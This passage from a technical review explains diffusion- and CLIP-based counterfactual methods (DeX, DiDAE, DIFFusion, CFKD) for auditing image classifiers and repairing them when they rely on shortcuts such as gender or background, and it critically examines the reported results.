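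1. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "romantic moment".
2. DeX forms every combination c of up to three tags.
3. For each combination, it computes e_c, the vector for a text with those tags minus the vector for a neutral text, and rescales it to length 1.
4. It subtracts e_c from the image vector x and checks whether the prediction changes from private to public.
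5. From the successful combinations, it selects up to three that balance a confident new prediction against a small change to the vector, while differing from one another.

At least one combination flipped the prediction for 99.43% of the correctly classified private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% of those in VISPR, another dataset. These rates are high partly because each photograph gets many attempts, since seven tags already give 63 combinations. Baia and Cavallaro therefore also tried 200 random vectors per photograph. At least one of these flipped the prediction for 22% of the PrivacyAlert photographs and 46% of the VISPR photographs. When they required at least 70% confidence in the new prediction, the rates fell to 3% and 26%. The GCD experiments lack this kind of baseline, though it is fair only if the random vectors are as long as the concept vectors.

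The classifier in these tests was linear, with a score of f(x) = w · x + b, which has a consequence that Baia and Cavallaro don't discuss:

f(x − e_c) = f(x) − w · e_c

Subtracting "woman" changes the score by the same amount for every photograph, whether or not it shows a woman. Each concept vector therefore acts as a global direction, although DeX presents its explanations as local. The photograph determines only which tags DeX tries and how much the score has to change. An auditor could rank the concepts for this classifier by w · e_c without using any photographs.

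Nobody can check by eye that a subtraction has removed the woman and kept the rest of the scene. The vectors do change a lot, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 between the original and edited versions. The tags can also be wrong or incomplete. For a photograph of six people around a table, the description mentioned the people, but the tags listed only objects such as the table, cups and backpacks. If the people made the photograph private, DeX could not name them as the reason.

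Baia and Cavallaro then grouped the explanations by topic. In VISPR, the reasons for privacy were varied and included documents, cars with visible number plates, smartphones and people at events. In PrivacyAlert, the reasons were mostly nudity, sexual content and intimate moments. They call this a thematic bias in the dataset. It isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far, because nudity is a good reason to keep a photograph private. But a classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may learn too narrow an idea of privacy and fail to mark a photographed passport as private. Baia and Cavallaro warn that other settings for the topic analysis might produce different groups.

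### What has no word

A named finding is much easier to use than a vector. A developer can count how many training photographs show glasses, and a doctor can say whether exudates matter. But a method that takes its names from a list can report only what the list includes. UMO's full list for faces has more than 30 categories and includes monocles and pince-nez, but not copyright tags. If a classifier relied on a copyright tag, UMO might well find an edit that adds one, but it would label the edit with the closest word on the list.

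A later method, *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), optimises text prompts until a diffusion model generates images that strongly activate the classifier, so it needs no dataset. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) isolates the features that were critical to a decision and describes those, rather than the classifier's whole representation of the image. It still finds its descriptions through CLIP, so it probably has trouble with features that CLIP can't match to a text.

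An auditor can estimate how much a shared direction's name leaves out by applying the direction and the named edit to the same photographs and comparing how many predictions each flips. If a direction named "glasses" flips 95% of predictions but adding glasses flips only 20%, the auditor should keep the vector and the edited pictures, because the rest of the effect may come from something nobody has named yet.

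## 2026: Reusable dictionaries of directions, and repairing the classifier

Most of the methods so far look for new directions for each new classifier, and people need time to work out what each direction changes. A hospital that retrains its X-ray classifier every few months would have to repeat the audit each time. In January 2026, Bender and Morik proposed the Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoder (DiDAE), which has one fixed set of directions that people interpret once and can then use on any number of classifiers. They also used the edited images to retrain the classifiers and try to remove suspected shortcuts.

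### A fixed dictionary

An ordinary DiffAE trains its encoder and denoising network together. DiDAE uses an existing encoder, such as CLIP's image encoder, and trains only the denoising network. The encoder's vector for a photograph, called an embedding, replaces the learned z_sem, and the denoising network learns to reconstruct photographs from their embeddings. To edit a photograph, DiDAE changes the embedding, keeps the noise code x_T and decodes the two together.

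The dictionary is a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, as many as there are numbers in the embedding. Each embedding z is a weighted sum of these directions, and the coefficient c_k = z · v_k measures how far z extends along v_k. Bender and Morik build the dictionary in one of two ways.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no labels. The embeddings of many images form the rows of a matrix Z, which SVD factorises as Z = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions, sorted by how much of the embeddings each one accounts for. Bender and Morik tried this on Square, a synthetic dataset in which each image shows a small square on a plain background. The first direction changed the brightness of the square and the fourth changed the background, but the second and third each mixed horizontal and vertical position. They point out that the choice of directions is not unique, since (1, 0)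 and (0, 1) describe a plane just as well as (1, 1) and (−1, 1) do. With faces, SVD might return two mixtures of gender and age instead of one direction for each.

If labels exist, orthogonal Procrustes alignment can avoid some of this mixing. The labels form a matrix S, with a row for each image and a column for each attribute. The method looks for perpendicular directions, the columns of Ω₁, that make the coefficients match the labels as closely as possible:

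minimise ‖ZΩ₁ − S‖², with ΩᵀΩ = I

The solution comes from another SVD, SᵀZ = UΣVᵀ, which gives Ω₁ = VUᵀ. Further perpendicular directions complete the dictionary Ω. The directions are perpendicular because the method requires it, so their being perpendicular is not evidence of how CLIP represents the attributes. If CLIP's directions for "blond" and "male" are not perpendicular, Procrustes has to turn at least one of them away from the attribute it is supposed to represent.

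### Reflection and boundary inversion

DiDAE can edit an image along v_k in two ways. *Component reflection* reverses the sign of the coefficient:

δ = −2c_k · v_k

Adding δ to an embedding whose coefficient is 0.3 changes that coefficient to −0.3 and leaves the others unchanged. This works best if a coefficient of zero is a neutral midpoint. If all photographs had coefficients between 2 and 4, reflection would produce values between −4 and −2, for which the decoder had no training examples.

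Reflection doesn't use the classifier under audit, so on its own it shows what the encoder represents. *Boundary inversion* brings in the classifier. DiDAE first fits a linear function of the embedding, w · z, to reproduce the classifier's scores. It then moves the embedding along v_k until this linear score has the same size but the opposite sign:

δ = −2 · (w · z) / (w · v_k) · v_k

The dot product of w and δ is −2(w · z), because the factors w · v_k cancel. The new score is therefore w · z − 2(w · z) = −(w · z).

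For example, let w = (0.8, 0.6) and z = (1, 0.5). The score is 0.8 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1. Along v₁ = (1, 0), the denominator is 0.8, so the embedding has to move −2.2/0.8 = −2.75 units. Along v₂ = (0, 1), it has to move −2.2/0.6 ≈ −3.67 units.

| Direction | After reflection | Score | After boundary inversion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−1.75, 0.5) | −1.1 |
| v₂ | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (1, −3.17) | −1.1 |

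Reflection flips the prediction along v₁ but not along v₂, which helps an auditor distinguish the two features. Boundary inversion flips the linear score along both, as it would along any direction that isn't parallel to the decision boundary, so the distance the embedding has to move is more informative than the flip itself. If a third direction had a weight of only 0.01 in w, the embedding would have to move 220 units along it, and the decoder probably wouldn't produce a recognisable face from the result.

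The linear function is also an approximation. A network trained from scratch may use a fine texture that CLIP's embedding leaves out, and then neither w nor any direction in the dictionary can represent it. An auditor should therefore check how closely w · z matches the classifier's scores, and run the original classifier on every decoded image.

Boundary inversion takes little compute because a formula gives the step size. GCD decodes 128 images to choose the step for one photograph, while DiDAE decodes one image for each direction.

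### Directions that describe the data

A direction doesn't need a classifier at all. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, took theirs from the average CLIP embeddings of two classes:

Δc = mean embedding of the target class − mean embedding of the original class

They wanted to teach people to recognise differences that are hard to put into words, such as those between two kinds of simulated black hole. Their method, DIFFusion, first recovers the random noise that a diffusion sampler would have had to add at each step to produce the photograph. It then runs the sampler again with the same noise, but replaces the embedding c with c + ω · Δc, where ω is the step size. In one example, a Monarch butterfly gains the black line across the wing that identifies the similar-looking Viceroy.

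A review reproduced in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark on AI-assisted peer review, credits DIFFusion with exposing dataset bias when the class means reflect context rather than the objects. This could happen with CelebA's training set, where women make up 94.3% of the blond class and 51.7% of the other class. If hair colour and gender contributed separately to the embedding, the difference between the class means would be the full difference in hair colour plus 0.43 times the difference between women and men. Moving a dark-haired man's embedding in that direction would make his hair fairer and his face more feminine.

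This would happen even if the classifier being audited used only hair colour, because the formula for Δc doesn't include a classifier. The direction shows a correlation that a classifier trained on these photographs could use, but not whether a particular classifier uses it.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

If a classifier does rely on gender, edited images can help to correct it. Bender and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between true and false counterfactuals, use the false ones as extra training data. Their procedure is called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

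1. For each training image, make a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to the other class.
2. Ask a teacher, who may be a person or another network, whether the feature that the label describes has changed.
3. If it has changed, discard the edited image. If it hasn't, add the image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

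Suppose an edit turns a photograph of a blond woman into one of a blond man, and the classifier's answer changes to "not blond". The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the edited photograph "blond" and it is added to the training data. If the original data had 490 blond women and 10 blond men, 300 such edits would raise the number of blond men to 310. Gender would then predict the label much less well.

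Reweighting methods such as GroupDRO can give more weight to the ten blond men but can't add new ones. CFKD can be used even when a dataset has no blond men. According to Delzer and Bender, an earlier version corrected classifiers in that situation.

Deciding when to stop is difficult because the validation photographs usually contain the same correlation as the training ones. Bender and colleagues therefore measure *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. If 30 of 100 edits change the hair before retraining and 90 do afterwards, feedback accuracy has risen from 30% to 90%.

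### Why one label per direction can be enough

Step 2 takes a lot of work for a human teacher, who has to judge N · M · K pairs of images, where N is the number of directions to examine, M is the number of classifiers to correct, and K is the number of counterfactuals for each direction and classifier. With 20 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, that is 10,000 judgements.

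DiDAE uses the same directions for every classifier. A person can look at a sample of edits along one direction, conclude that it changes gender but not hair, and apply that judgement to every image edited along it. This takes N judgements, or 20 in the example. If the dictionary came from labelled attributes, the labels can provide the judgements automatically.

The saving depends on each direction making the same kind of change in every photograph. If a direction mostly changes gender but also darkens the hair of a tenth of the women, their edited photographs go into the training data labeled "blond" even though their hair is now brown. Someone judging each pair individually would probably catch this. Bender and Morik don't report how often a direction's label would have been wrong for an individual image.

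The N labels can also be reused only for classifiers with the same task. A change of hair colour is a true counterfactual for a blond-hair classifier but a false one for a gender classifier. It would be safer to record what each direction changes, then use that to decide whether it is a true or false counterfactual for each task.

### What DiDAE repaired

Bender and Morik tested this on Square and on photographs from CelebA. In Square, the task is to classify the brightness of a small square, and the planted shortcut is the brightness of the background. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to classify hair colour, and the shortcut is gender. In both training sets, the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the images. The test sets had 1,000 images each, balanced so that the shortcut did not predict the label.

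They report average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of label and shortcut. A network that used only the shortcut would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, for an average of 50%. The uncorrected ResNet-18 for Square scored 51.1%, so it had hardly learned to use the small square.

The comparison includes three correction methods besides GroupDRO. DFR retrains only the network's last layer, on a small balanced dataset. P-ClArC removes the direction associated with the shortcut from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.

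| Average group accuracy | CelebA-Blond | Square |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD with DiDAE | 78.3% | 91.9% |
| DFR | 77.5% | 52.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| P-ClArC | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Uncorrected | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| GroupDRO | 73.0% | 61.3% |

The improvement on Square is large, but the dataset suits the method. The encoder for Square was a custom network that Bender and Morik had trained to measure four quantities: the two brightnesses and the square's two coordinates. The shortcut was therefore one of the few things the dictionary could represent. CelebA-Blond, where the encoder was CLIP, is closer to a real audit, and the improvement there was only four percentage points.

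Even the size of that improvement is uncertain. Bender and Morik define the *gain* as the share of the remaining errors that the repair removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

Going from 74.3% to 78.3% is a gain of 4.0/25.7, or about 16%, but another of their tables gives 20.4%. Delzer and Bender report 72.7% accuracy for an uncorrected network on what appears to be the same task. Starting from 72.7%, the gain would be 20.5%, so the two tables probably used different baselines. The DFR comparison is also inconsistent. Delzer and Bender's scores for the other three rival methods match those above, but they give DFR 73.1% instead of 77.5%. DiDAE's lead over DFR is therefore either 5.2 points or 0.8, and a lead of 0.8 points is too small to mean much on 1,000 images.

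Bender and Morik also corrected linear classifiers that work directly on CLIP embeddings. On CelebA-Blond, this raised average group accuracy from 55.0% to 72.3%, while deleting the shortcut's direction from the embeddings raised it to 66.8%. They suggest that CLIP encodes the same information in several perpendicular directions, so deleting one leaves gender encoded in the others. When DiDAE decodes a face with a different gender and CLIP encodes the new picture, all these directions change together.

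### Fast edits and good edits

For comparison, Bender and Morik ran CFKD with four slower methods of making counterfactuals, chiefly the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues had designed to meet their criteria for a good counterfactual. SCE searches separately for each image by following the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier. After finding one edit, it blocks that change and looks for another, but it typically finds only one or two per image. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME.

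These are the results for the ResNet-18 on CelebA-Blond. The non-adversarial flip rate counts only flips that also occur in a distilled copy of the classifier.

| | Non-adversarial flip rate | Gain | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 92.0% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 20.4% | 12.04 |
| ACE | 26.5% | 19.9% | 0.01 |
| DiME | 20.0% | 18.3% | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | −5.6% | 1.25 |

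At these speeds, DiDAE would need less than a minute and a half to make 1,000 counterfactuals, while SCE would need about 14 hours. On the smaller Square images, DiDAE made about 64 per second. These figures exclude the time needed to train the decoder.

DiDAE flipped less than half as many predictions as SCE. DDIM inversion loses detail, and Bender and Morik also suspect that some edited embeddings lie outside the range the decoder can handle. The linear approximation probably contributes too, because an edit can reverse w · z without reversing the ResNet's prediction. SCE may also have an advantage on this measure, since it uses one distilled copy of the classifier to search for edits that should work on another copy.

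The gains differ much less than the flip rates. SCE's flip rate was more than three times that of ACE, but its gain was only 3.5 points higher. On Square, with the linear classifier, the SVD dictionary had a lower flip rate than the Procrustes dictionary (10.0% vs. 22.5%) but a higher gain (74.4% vs. 70.4%). Apparently, a method that flips few predictions can still supply enough useful training images. The flip rate therefore seems a poor guide to choosing a method for repairing a classifier.

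### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with the other four correction methods under difficult conditions. They used five datasets, four of them in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label for 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it matched the label for half of the images in one class, and only the other class was skewed. Each of these eight versions had 1,000 images for training and validation combined, so the rarest group had eight training images and two validation images.

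The remaining dataset, Follicles, has a naturally occurring shortcut. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to tell whether a follicle has started to grow. A classifier should use the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so it can use size instead.

| Average group accuracy | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Best rival | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
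| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 51.1% | 79.6% (RR-ClArC) | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 68.1% | 92.4% (RR-ClArC) | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% (RR-ClArC) | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark | 59.4% | 80.5% (RR-ClArC) | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | Gender | 72.7% | 74.5% (RR-ClArC) | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | Gender | 76.2% | 78.6% (RR-ClArC) | 87.2% |
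| Breast tissue, symmetric | Hospital's colour tint | 55.3% | 81.3% (RR-ClArC) | 78.7% |
| Breast tissue, asymmetric | Hospital's colour tint | 75.4% | 81.8% (DFR) | 75.4% |
| Follicles | Size | 72.5% | 82.7% (DFR) | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine and second on two. The exception was the asymmetric breast-tissue data, where average accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals and found them plausible, so they couldn't explain the failure. CFKD's narrow lead on Follicles may be due to chance, because the test set had only about 150 images.

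This is good evidence for CFKD, but the teacher was an oracle trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. A practitioner with such data could use the oracle as the classifier. The rival methods also had privileged information, the true group labels. When Delzer and Bender estimated these labels with SpRAy instead, most of the rivals' scores fell, and SpRAy produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA-Blond. CFKD was unaffected because it doesn't use group labels.

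The conditions were also unfavourable to two of the competing methods. DFR works best with images the network hasn't trained on, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the networks already classified perfectly. GroupDRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already biased. The study isn't an independent check, because Bender, one of its two authors, also helped to develop CFKD and DiDAE. CFKD made its counterfactuals with SCE, so the results don't show whether a fixed dictionary would do as well.

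### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Suppose accuracy on blond men rises after an auditor finds a direction that changes apparent gender and adds the edited photographs to the training data. The classifier may have relied on gender, or it may simply have had too few blond men to learn from. Its errors on them could have come from darker shades of blond, shorter haircuts or different lighting, and hundreds of extra pictures of blond men would help with each of these.

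The teacher also adds information. Every edited image returned to the training data is one that the teacher and the classifier labeled differently. Delzer and Bender point out that such images improve the classifier wherever it makes mistakes, even if the images don't belong to a rare group. The classifier could therefore improve by learning more about hair, even if the auditor hasn't identified what caused the original errors.

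Entangled edits can also be effective for repair. If an edit changes gender, make-up and the background but keeps the hair blond, the retrained classifier may learn to ignore all three, but the auditor still wouldn't know which of them the classifier had used before. The background may be a second shortcut in CelebA-Blond. When Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on the dataset, the images often formed groups by background colour instead of gender, which suggests that the background also predicted the label in their sample. Average group accuracy covered only groups defined by hair and gender, so it could have improved while the classifier kept using the background.

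A failed repair also doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. CFKD didn't help on the asymmetric breast-tissue data, even though the correlation with the hospital's colours was planted and accuracy on the worst group was poor. The generator could be one reason for such failures. If most of the returned images belong to one class, traces left by the decoder will predict that class. The network could then learn to label "blond men with decoder traces" correctly without improving on real images of blond men.

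A control experiment would make a successful repair more convincing. Bender and colleagues compare CFKD with augmentation by an ordinary diffusion model, which adds generated variations of the training images without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. To test a particular diagnosis, the auditor could retrain one copy of the classifier on edits that change gender, and another on the same number of edits that change something unrelated, such as head pose. Both copies should receive the same number of images from each class. The auditor would then compare their accuracy on real photographs of blond men, and count how often a gender edit that leaves the hair blond still changes their predictions. Those edits should come from a different generator, so that neither copy could have learned its traces.

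Suppose gender edits flip 65% of the original classifier's predictions, but flip 60% after it is retrained on pose edits and 8% after it is retrained on gender edits. If retraining on gender edits also raises accuracy on real blond men much more than retraining on pose edits does, a general shortage of training data can't easily explain the difference. The 65% measured before retraining would still be the direct evidence that the original classifier responded to gender.
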